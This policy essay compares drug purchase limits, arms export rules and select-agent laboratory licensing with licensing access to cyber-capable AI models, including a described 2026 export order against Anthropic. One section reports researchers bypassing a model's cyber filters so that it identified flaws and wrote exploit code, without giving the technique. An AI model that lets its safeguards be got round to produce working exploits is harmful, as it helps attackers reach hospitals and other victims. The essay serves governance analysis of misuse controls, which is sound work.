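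NPLEx adds up each person's purchases but cannot directly show pharmacists that 112 customers are supplying the same producer. An AI provider that keeps logs has an advantage here, because it may notice that 50 accounts are being used to attack the same bank, even if each stays under its limit. It should look for such groups as well as for individuals who exceed their limits.

It should also report a suspicious group when it cuts the accounts off, since an unreported block could deprive investigators of the kind of leads that Indiana and Tennessee lost. Letting the work continue to gather evidence would be much riskier than letting someone buy an extra box of tablets, because the next answer might be a working exploit.

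Work split between companies is harder to detect. If Anthropic and OpenAI each allow 20 hours, a user with an account at both gets 40. A shared register of customers could also keep a running total of each user's hours, but only across the companies that joined, just as NPLEx covers only participating states.

Some users could still switch to a foreign provider outside the register or a downloaded model. Well-funded attackers are the most likely to have these alternatives, much as large methamphetamine producers had other sources of chemicals. A usage limit would mostly affect people with less money or skill.

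One of the best arguments for purchase limits also does not apply to AI. Children in Oregon homes were safer when methamphetamine production moved from their kitchens to Mexico, but a hospital under attack is no safer when the attacker switches from Claude to a downloaded model, unless that model is worse, slower or more expensive to use.

### What a limit can achieve if attackers will switch

A limit can still cause a useful delay. In 1995 the price of methamphetamine took four months to recover, and its purity took up to 18 months. A similar delay could be more useful in cybersecurity, because if defenders find and patch a flaw in that time, an attacker who later gets an equally capable model can't exploit that flaw in the patched systems.

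The limit therefore has to leave defenders free to work. Mississippi's prescription rule applied to everyone with a cold, and pseudoephedrine sales fell by about three-quarters. A cyber limit that cut defensive work as much could waste the time it was meant to gain. Licensed defenders should have a much higher limit than unlicensed users, or no limit.

Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the 1995 result to a few firms supplying most of the ingredients. The supply of a new AI capability is similarly concentrated when only one or two companies offer it and nobody has published an equivalent model. A limit will probably do the most good in that period and less with each new alternative. The regulator should set a date to review the limit, and end it earlier if anyone can download a model that does the work as well.

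The number of blocked requests would be a poor measure of whether a limit on model access works. NPLEx blocked hundreds of thousands of sales in 2011, while laboratory counts in the states that had tracked sales the longest were at their highest since the restrictions began. A regulator would learn more from what criminals pay for access to a capable model and how quickly they exploit newly disclosed flaws. If neither changes after the limit begins, attackers have probably found another source, and the limit is mainly slowing defenders down.

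## Munitions rules: licensing information and foreign nationals

ITAR, the State Department's arms export rules, covers an engineer telling a colleague how a missile finds its target as well as the missile itself. Of the four regimes, it therefore comes closest to licensing knowledge, which can't be rationed like cold tablets because the person who shares it still has it. ITAR also depends more than the others on nationality. An American engineer can lawfully show a drawing to an American co-worker but commit a crime by showing it to a foreign one without a license.

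### From the Munitions List to a licence

Suppose an American company has designed a military night-vision sight and wants a Norwegian firm to make some of the parts. It would normally go through four steps:

1. The company checks whether the US Munitions List covers the sight. If it does, ITAR also controls the "technical data" about it.
2. The company registers with the State Department every year and names its owners and senior officers. It must report a change of leadership within five days and give 60 days' notice before selling itself to a foreign buyer. Registration does not authorise any export.
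3. The company asks for approval of the transfer. A single set of drawings needs a licence that names the recipient and the purpose. A longer collaboration needs a technical assistance agreement, and production in Norway needs a manufacturing licence agreement.
4. After the transfer, the company keeps records for five years. The Norwegian firm needs the State Department's permission before it passes the drawings to anyone else.

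In Anthropic's programme for testing firms, a firm likewise qualifies first and then applies separately for each service it wants to sell to clients.

Technical data means information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a listed item. It can be a blueprint, an email or a spoken answer. ITAR excludes general principles taught in universities, basic marketing descriptions and information in the public domain. The public domain includes books on sale, library holdings and ordinary published research.

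Under the deemed export rule, showing technical data to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares controlled information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which the law treats as an export to Canada. Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

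The State Department applies the rule more strictly than the Commerce Department does under its parallel export rules. Commerce looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while State looks at every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. If an engineer was born in Iran, became a Canadian citizen and now works in Texas on a visa, Commerce would treat a disclosure to that engineer as an export to Canada, and State would treat it as an export to both Canada and Iran.

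Exemptions remove the need for a licence in some cases. The broadest are for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude some items, such as biological agents. American universities can share some unclassified data without a licence with full-time foreign employees who live in the United States. A company decides for itself whether an exemption applies, and it is liable if it is wrong.

### Disclosure and penalties

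The State Department cannot monitor engineers' conversations, so it relies heavily on companies to report their own violations. A company that discovers a violation can notify the department and send a full account within 60 days, which usually reduces the penalty. If the violation involves China, Russia or another country under an arms embargo, the company has to report it.

Prosecutors must prove that a violation was wilful to get a prison sentence, but a civil penalty does not require proof of intent. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for each violation was about $1.27 million or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. The department can also bar a company from exporting arms.

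In 2007 ITT, then the American military's main supplier of night-vision equipment, pleaded guilty to sending specifications for night-vision parts to companies in China, Singapore and Britain without permission, and to leaving important facts out of its reports to the State Department. It had sent the specifications partly to buy the parts more cheaply. The settlement came to $100 million, half of which ITT could work off by developing better night-vision technology for the Army. This was a sensible remedy because a fine could not undo the leak.

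RTX, the maker of Patriot missiles, agreed in August 2024 to pay $200 million over 750 alleged civil violations. Employees had carried laptops containing technical data into Russia, Iran and Lebanon. The company had also misclassified some items and shared data about them without the right licences. RTX disclosed all the violations itself. The State Department let it spend half the penalty on improving compliance and required it to hire an outside compliance officer.

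A smaller case that autumn concerned only deemed exports. Precision Castparts, which makes metal parts for aircraft, agreed to pay $3 million after foreign employees in the United States had access to technical data without a licence.

An AI provider can log every answer its model gives, so it would rely less on self-reporting than the State Department does. But RTX's record suggests that a licence for cyber-capable models should reward self-reporting too, because a security firm will often be the only one to know that an employee copied an exploit from the provider's system and took it elsewhere.

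### The encryption dispute

Until 1996 the Munitions List covered most encryption software. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption method. Officials ruled that he needed one for both the source code and his paper explaining it. After he sued in 1995, they dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code.

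In another case from those years, the State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export *Applied Cryptography*, a book containing printed encryption code, but required a licence for a floppy disk with the same code.

In December 1996 a federal judge ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it required Bernstein to get the government's permission before he could speak. President Clinton had already ordered that regulation of civilian encryption move to the Commerce Department, and the new rules took effect at the end of the month. They still required a licence to post most encryption source code online, so Bernstein continued his case.

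He won again in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that appeals within the department had no deadline, and that rejected applicants could not go to court. The judges stressed that they were ruling on source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, and did not hold that all software is speech.

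The decision does not bind other courts, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. According to Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), courts have since considered how far a program works as a tool and how far it expresses something. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with a model, but not its weights. They also expect courts to let the government require approval before a company releases a model or offers access to it, provided the procedure has enough safeguards.

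A licence to use a hosted model is further from Bernstein's case than a ban on publishing code, but the conditions attached to it could raise the same problem. If a licensed researcher used a model to find a flaw, and the licence forbade presenting the exploit at a conference without official approval, the researcher would have much the same complaint as Bernstein. A law that sets clear criteria, a short deadline and a right to go to court would be easier to defend.

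The encryption controls also had a commercial cost. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. His examples include encryption, night vision and commercial satellites.

### When a model's answer counts as controlled data

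ITAR applies to technical data whether a person or a machine wrote it. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert who had classified items for the State Department. In at least one category of the Munitions List, every model produced information that ITAR would probably control. The testers asked direct questions without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. They did not build anything from the answers, so they could not confirm that they were accurate.

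A company could often say truthfully that its model only repeats public information, but a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. The model's answer does not enter the public domain merely because anyone can use the model, since only one person receives that answer.

The article concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access. On this reading, the company could be liable for a civil violation even if a user tricked the model into answering. Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on the question when the article appeared.

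Exploits fit these rules less neatly than missile designs. Since 2022 Commerce has controlled systems that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software", and some of the know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A model's explanation of how to write an attack might therefore need a licence even if the finished attack does not. The rules exclude information exchanged to report flaws or respond to break-ins. A separate exception allows many exports without a licence, unless the exporter has reason to know that the recipient will use the item on computers without permission.

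That exception depends partly on what the recipient means to do, much as Anthropic's access tiers do. In June 2026 Commerce chose nationality instead.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its own regulations, not under ITAR. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence from then on. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

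Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Lutnick cited this risk and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

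A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to the letter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with filters meant to block dangerous cyber work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Officials considered this grave. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), they said the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model and that Anthropic did not take their concerns seriously enough. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation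 of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

Anthropic gave a very different account. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, without details of the security concern. The company described the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first called and asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that it had not refused to fix anything. Anthropic did support a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

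Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the dispute.

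Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and stood to benefit from this result. But it named the models, so others could check the comparisons, while the government has not published its evaluation. On the public evidence, the Amazon bypass gave an attacker very little. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a foreign intelligence service would find a more dangerous one, since Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

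Even then, restricting access by nationality was a poor remedy, because the order left Americans free to use the model, and an American criminal could use the same bypass as a Russian officer.

The government withdrew the controls in two stages:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence needed for any foreign national or foreign destination | The same |
| June 26 | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence still needed |
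| June 30 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. In the June 30 letter, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) analyses, Lutnick listed three commitments from the company: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say what would count as a breach or offer the company a hearing before the requirement was reimposed.

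### Is using a model an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might control: the model's weights, particular dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but ordinary users of a hosted model never receive them, so a rule on weights would mainly affect the provider's foreign staff. A rule on outputs would affect users, but only when the model produced something controlled. The June order covered all access, the option with the weakest legal support.

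The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. The law firm Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that Commerce did not already have the power to regulate it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies a further difficulty in the text of the deemed export rule. Commerce's version covers the "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the code. The government could answer that a rival can extract some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on a large number of Fable's answers. But the rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from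 one to something like its source code.

Legion, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, used these arguments when it sued the government on June 23 to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later. A licensing law for cyber-capable models could avoid this dispute by explicitly covering access to hosted models instead of treating each login as an export.

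### Telling users apart

Anthropic cut off all users to comply with a rule about foreigners, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but a user may not be a citizen of the country they log in from.

Suppose the six-person firm that tests hospitals includes an American, a Canadian on a work visa and an Indian citizen with a green card. The order would have barred only the Canadian. A provider that checked only passports would also have wrongly barred the Indian tester, and one that checked only locations would have let in all three.

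Many people also use a model without an account with its provider. A company may connect Claude to its sales software or to an automated agent, and any employee or contractor can then send it requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to trace all these connections and find out whether foreign staff could reach the models through them, which few companies could have done over a weekend.

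Arms makers can obey a nationality rule because they check each employee's status before granting access to controlled files. The select agent programme also excludes people partly by citizenship, but there the FBI checks each scientist, and the laboratory waits for the result before granting access. By contrast, on June 12 Commerce created a category and made it binding immediately, before anyone had checked who fell into it.

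The exemption of June 26 was much easier to apply. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that it covered more than 100 American institutions. Anthropic only had to know which institution held an account, not the nationality of each employee. The Commerce Department's November rule on advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took a similar approach. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The operators have to investigate who owns their customers, which takes work, and a customer can hide behind a shell company. But a data centre has far fewer corporate customers than Claude has users.

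If Congress still wanted to restrict some nationalities, a government agency could check each person's status once and issue a licence number. The AI provider would check the number at login. Providers would need time to build this check before the rule took effect, and a fallback to keep verified users online if the system failed.

### Research teams

The June 12 order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, presumably including some of the people best able to repair Fable 5's safeguards. They stayed under the licence requirement for two weeks while the company worked on the repair.

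A lasting nationality rule would affect much of the industry. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Such a rule would bar a smaller share, because that figure includes green-card holders and citizens, even Americans who studied overseas.

Arms makers and universities use technology control plans, which set out which employees may see controlled information and how the organisation will screen, train and monitor them. The article recommends such plans for AI laboratories, with two changes. The laboratory should record employees' prompts and the model's outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that is not in any file. It should also match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most staff would need only basic checks, while someone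 able to copy the weights or turn off the safeguards would face the most thorough review.

Under an existing ITAR rule, an approved foreign company that employs people from third countries can in some cases give them access after screening them for substantive contacts with countries of concern, such as regular travel or business ties. Two employees of the same nationality can therefore be treated differently. This screening takes the employer more work than a passport check, but it more directly addresses the risk that someone will pass information on.

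Some cases would still need a licence. Each Commerce application for a deemed export covers one employee, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a laboratory might have to keep a Chinese researcher out of weapons-related tests altogether.

Such delays can make models less safe. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how AI companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, often with help from British, Canadian or European specialists. An export authorisation can take a month or more, while companies feel pressure to finish the tests within weeks. They can then postpone the release, leave out the foreign experts or risk breaking the law. Companies testing cyber capabilities could face the same choice if a licensing law restricted foreign nationals. Officials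 could reduce the delay by approving named specialists for several years, as both departments can already do.

Employers can also apply export rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had cited export compliance to demand unnecessary documents from green-card holders, who do not need an export licence. A new cyber rule would have to make clear whom it covers, or firms may avoid hiring anyone with a foreign passport.

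### Allies

An order against all foreign nationals applies equally to a British hospital's security team and a Russian intelligence officer. ITAR has exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but the June 12 order had none. The first group of organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 was American.

According to Semafor, U.S. officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The Commerce Department could have investigated that company or excluded it by name without cutting off the rest of South Korea.

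Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies were frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the episode gives other countries a reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Britain and the European Union had announced plans for more independent AI at about the same time, but the order cannot have caused these plans, because such projects take years to prepare. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them.

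A foreign hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June could still use Kimi K2.7, which had matched it on the flaws in the Amazon report. A licence that regularly excluded allied defenders would give them a reason to switch permanently. American officials would then have less influence over how those defenders used AI, and an American provider could no longer see or report misuse on their accounts.

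## Losses, accidents and insiders in licensed laboratories

The FBI blames the 2001 anthrax letters on an American scientist who had lawful access to anthrax at an Army laboratory, so a nationality rule would not have stopped him. The letters led Congress to build FSAP, the strictest of the four regimes, and its record is good evidence of what close supervision does and doesn't prevent.

### What inspectors check

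FSAP inspectors visit a laboratory before its first registration and normally return before each renewal, at least every three years. They also make at least one spot check between renewals, often unannounced, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya. An accident or a major change in the research can lead to another visit. Federal regulations let inspectors arrive without notice and copy any relevant record (eCFR).

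Inspectors work through checklists, examine locks and safety equipment, interview staff, and compare the laboratory's records with what is in the building. For each agent in long-term storage, the laboratory must record where it came from, which freezer holds it, and who took it out and put it back. It must also log everyone who enters a room containing listed agents. When a lead scientist leaves, or something under that scientist's control goes missing, the laboratory must recount everything that scientist had in long-term storage. A laboratory with Tier 1 agents must also show that guards or police can arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or that its barriers would delay an intruder until they arrive.

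Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program aim to send their report within 30 business days and urgent findings within ten business days. The program issued ten urgent findings to four institutions in 2024. It issued two in 2025, but it probably also carried out fewer inspections. Its report counts imply about 169, down from 196, and a government shutdown limited its work from October 1 to November 12.

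### Transfers, corrective plans and suspensions

A laboratory can't simply post a listed agent to a colleague elsewhere. A transfer normally goes through four steps:

1. The laboratories ask FSAP for approval. The recipient must hold a registration for that agent, and so must the sender, unless the agent is an import or comes from an exempt laboratory.
2. FSAP's approval lasts 30 days and lapses at once if the facts behind it change.
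3. Someone with FBI clearance packs the shipment.
4. The recipient confirms delivery within two business days. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must tell FSAP immediately.

FSAP approved 231 transfers in 2024, and laboratories cancelled 47 of them before shipping. Nearly a third of the approved transfers came from unregistered senders, either as imports or as patient and animal samples that turned out to contain a listed agent.

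A laboratory's corrective action plan lists each repair and its deadline. Two institutions were on such plans in 2024, one of them since 2020. A suspension is much harsher because the laboratory must immediately stop using the affected agents, secure them, and follow the government's instructions on what to do with them. FSAP suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, when it had about 300 registered institutions. In 2024 it referred one institution to the Department of Agriculture's enforcement office over its inventory and records.

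### No thefts, nine losses and 273 releases

In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts to the Federal Select Agent Program, which passed all nine cases to the FBI. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after using up a vial.

They also reported 273 releases. A release is any exposure of a worker or any escape of germs beyond the innermost safety barrier, so a needle prick or a bite from an infected mouse counts. None of the releases caused illness, death or spread.

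Registered laboratories sent 83 of these reports. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories, which may handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. These laboratories don't have to register if they report the agent and then transfer or destroy it, usually within seven days. They provided medical checks or treatment to 876 people, nearly five per report. Registered laboratories did so for 69 people, fewer than two for each release that needed it. Much of the difference is probably because registered laboratories know which agent they are handling.

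A high number of reports can be a good sign, and better than silence, because a worker who reports a needle prick can start antibiotics before falling ill. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed agent, and the university did not report it. A watchdog group uncovered the infection the next year through public records requests. The CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

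Thefts could have occurred without being reported, because inventories cover vials in storage, and a scientist can take a few drops from a working flask and grow a new supply. ProPublica reported that security experts from Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the Army institute at the centre of the anthrax case and found little way to detect such diversion.

### The anthrax letters

The letters reached news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001. At least 22 people developed anthrax, five of whom died, and about 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution.

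The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traces the spores to a flask that he had created and looked after. He had worked alone in that laboratory late at night just before both sets of letters went out, which he rarely did at other times, and he could not explain why. Investigators say they ruled out everyone else with access to the flask or to samples he had sent to two other laboratories. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

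The scientific part of this case is weaker than the Justice Department's summary suggests. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) supports the findings that the letters contained the Ames strain and that their spores shared genetic features with those in the flask. But it found that investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. Someone would have had to grow at least one further batch to make the powder. The report concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it took no position on anyone's guilt. The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on circumstantial evidence that no jury tested.

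His vetting failed whether or not he was guilty. A court-ordered panel concluded that his long history of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance and access to dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare. He had not disclosed his illness on medical forms, and officials did not follow up, The Washington Times (2011) reported. The panel found that officials could have obtained his medical records if they had pursued them, according to Good Morning America. The panel knew how the FBI's investigation had ended, so the warning signs may have looked clearer to it than they would have to a supervisor in 2001.

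The first reforms did not fix this. The Army gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and did not have to recheck clearance holders periodically until 2009, according to CBS News. The Army cut off his access to the Ames strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. He would have needed to pass the new FBI records check to keep working until then, but the panel found the warning signs mostly in medical files.

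### Suitability checks for Tier 1 work

The suitability rules for Tier 1 work date from 2012. Staff must report problems that could affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and attend a yearly briefing on insider threats. Only people with specific approval may enter outside normal hours. Ivins would have needed such approval for his late nights, but this last rule does not require a second person in the room.

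Each institution designs its own suitability assessment, and there is no reliable formula for one. No member of the court-ordered panel believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 8,902 people approved by FSAP would put about 89 innocent people under suspicion, perhaps in a year when none of those approved was an attacker. Staff who fear for their jobs may also avoid treatment or keep quiet about concerns over a colleague.

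Investigators can suspect the wrong insider too. In 2002 the public learned that the FBI was investigating Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute. The FBI later cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a company laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample had come from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that killed spores with radiation and sent them to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. Dugway had been shipping live spores for about a decade. When the Pentagon tested 33 of Dugway's supposedly dead batches, 17 contained live anthrax. Nearly 200 laboratories had received suspect material, directly or from another recipient, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

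Dugway's staff had tested only a small part of each batch of irradiated spores and missed survivors. Dead spores are not a select agent, so once the staff wrongly judged the spores dead, the shipments needed no FSAP approval and the recipients needed neither a registration nor FBI checks.

In January 2016 the CDC proposed stricter biosafety rules in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2016). Under the rules adopted a year later, a laboratory must prove that its method of killing an agent works, keep a written procedure for testing whether any of the agent has survived, and review the method every year. The lead scientist signs a certificate that accompanies each shipment. The responsible official must investigate any failure, and must report it to the government immediately if the cause is unclear or the material has already moved elsewhere.

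Registration also misses material that nobody has declared. In 2014 government scientists found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland. Listed agents have turned up in places not registered for them at least 100 times since 2003, and Federal Register (2024) proposes to regulate such discoveries.

### Insiders and mistakes in AI access

The background checks that Anthropic requires in its upper tiers can reveal a fraud conviction, but they can't predict whether a trusted tester will start selling exploits two years later because of debts or a grudge.

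A provider that keeps logs could notice such a change sooner than the Army could, because it can compare a tester's work with their usual pattern on the same day. Investigators studied Ivins's hours only after the attacks. Work on a target that no client has authorised would be a much better warning sign than late hours, since security staff often deal with break-ins at night.

FSAP's figures suggest that honest mistakes will be far more common than deliberate wrongdoing. A tester might mistype an internet address and attack the wrong company, or leave a working exploit in a public code repository. A firm that expects to lose access over such a mistake will be tempted to hide it. FSAP received 83 release reports from registered laboratories in 2024 and did not suspend any of the laboratories. An AI provider could likewise promise that a mistake reported promptly will not, by itself, cause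 a firm to lose access.

Security testers can make an error much like Dugway's. They sometimes disable part of an exploit before putting it in a client's report or a training course. If a reader can easily restore that part, the firm has distributed a working attack labelled as harmless. A firm should write down how it disables exploits and have a colleague of the tester try to restore each one before it is released. That would be stricter than the FSAP certificate, which the scientist in charge of the work signs.

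### Could an AI provider inspect its customers?

A provider could do part of an FSAP inspection without leaving its own office.

| What FSAP inspectors examine | Nearest equivalent at a security firm | Can the provider check it remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Who entered the laboratory, and when | Who used the model, and when | Yes, unless staff share a login |
| Locks and alarms | Login rules and device security | Partly |
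| Whether the research matches the registration | Whether the target's owner agreed to the test | Only with the client's documents |
| Stored vials against the inventory | Exploits saved on the firm's computers | No |
| What staff know and do | The same | Only by talking to them |

The upper tiers would need a manageable number of inspections. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in June, close to FSAP's 230 institutions. At FSAP's 2024 rate, Glasswing's members would need about 170 inspections a year. Five pairs of inspectors would be enough if each pair could complete 40 a year. Google's 650 Fairwind partners would need about 550 inspections a year and 14 pairs.

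Authority and trust would be harder problems than staffing. FSAP's inspectors have a legal right to enter, while a provider has only the rights its contract gives it. The provider also earns money from the firms it would inspect and may compete with them, as Anthropic does by selling its own code scanner. A firm's files could reveal unfixed flaws in the systems of clients who never agreed to share that information with an AI company. An independent inspector whose findings every provider accepted would avoid some of these conflicts and spare firms repeated visits. The providers should choose the inspector, because one chosen by the firm would have a reason to be lenient.

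For the six-person firm that tests hospitals, an inspection by video call might be enough. The inspector could pick three sessions from the model's logs, ask for each hospital's signed permission, and phone one of the hospitals to confirm it. This would probably expose a tester who attacked systems without permission, but it would not catch one who did only authorised work and then sold copies of the exploits.

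## Hosted models as custody, and the limit set by released weights

Licensed users of controlled drugs and select agents take possession of them, so the DEA and FSAP have to find out afterwards what the users did with them. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider can refuse a customer's next request. This custody makes a hosted model easier to license than anything in the four older regimes. But it doesn't extend to what the model produces, and it loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally good model.

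### Control after approval

Customers had no copy of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to keep when Anthropic shut the models off in June 2026, unlike patients, who keep their tablets when the DEA revokes their doctor's registration.

A provider can also change a hosted model after approving the customer. Purdue's harder-to-crush OxyContin tablets of 2010 did not affect the old ones already in people's homes, whereas Anthropic's new filter applied to every Fable 5 user as soon as the model came back. The drawback for customers is that a model may suddenly start refusing a security firm's usual work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists freedom from such changes among the benefits of downloadable models.

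Expiring login keys limit the damage from theft. If a customer replaces a key every seven days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the key has three and a half days left on average. That can still be enough time to build an attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a model that built a working attack on the Firefox browser in 12 hours. The caps on users in Anthropic's upper tiers also help, because they leave fewer people to monitor and fewer logins to steal.

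### Data retention and the ban on resale

A provider can investigate past use only if it kept records. Anthropic therefore makes data retention a condition of joining its Cyber Verification Program, including for most customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. On Google's agent platform, an approved customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

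Conversations with Mythos models are usually kept for 30 days, so an investigator who traces an attack to a customer six weeks later may find the record gone. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme with no retention, provided that they work only on their own systems. They may have good reasons for confidentiality, but they also leave an investigator the least evidence.

Logs can contain details of unfixed flaws in a company's systems, so many security teams would rather not leave them with an AI provider. Anthropic is building a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Once the system is generally available, eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud infrastructure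 they control. Anthropic would then have to make sure a dishonest customer could not delete evidence of misuse.

The limits on serving customers stop an approved firm from becoming a distributor to people nobody has approved. They get stricter as the firm's client gets closer to the model:

| What the firm offers | What its client can do | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Separate approval |
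| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Separate approval, for Defense Access only, with data retention on |
| Any other product | Write prompts, for example | Not available yet |

Under the arms rules, a Norwegian parts maker also needs permission to pass on American drawings, but it holds the drawings and could share them without asking. A client who receives only a finished report, however, has no model to pass on.

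Anthropic still has to trust the firm to some extent, because no software setting would stop a tester from pasting a client's question into Claude and emailing back the answer. The log might reveal this, which is a good reason to require log retention whenever a firm builds a product for outside customers.

### What leaves the provider's computers

A provider that hosts a model has custody of it, but not of the exploits a user makes with it and still has after losing the account. A cyber licence would therefore need rules on storing and deleting exploits, much like the rules for vials of select agents.

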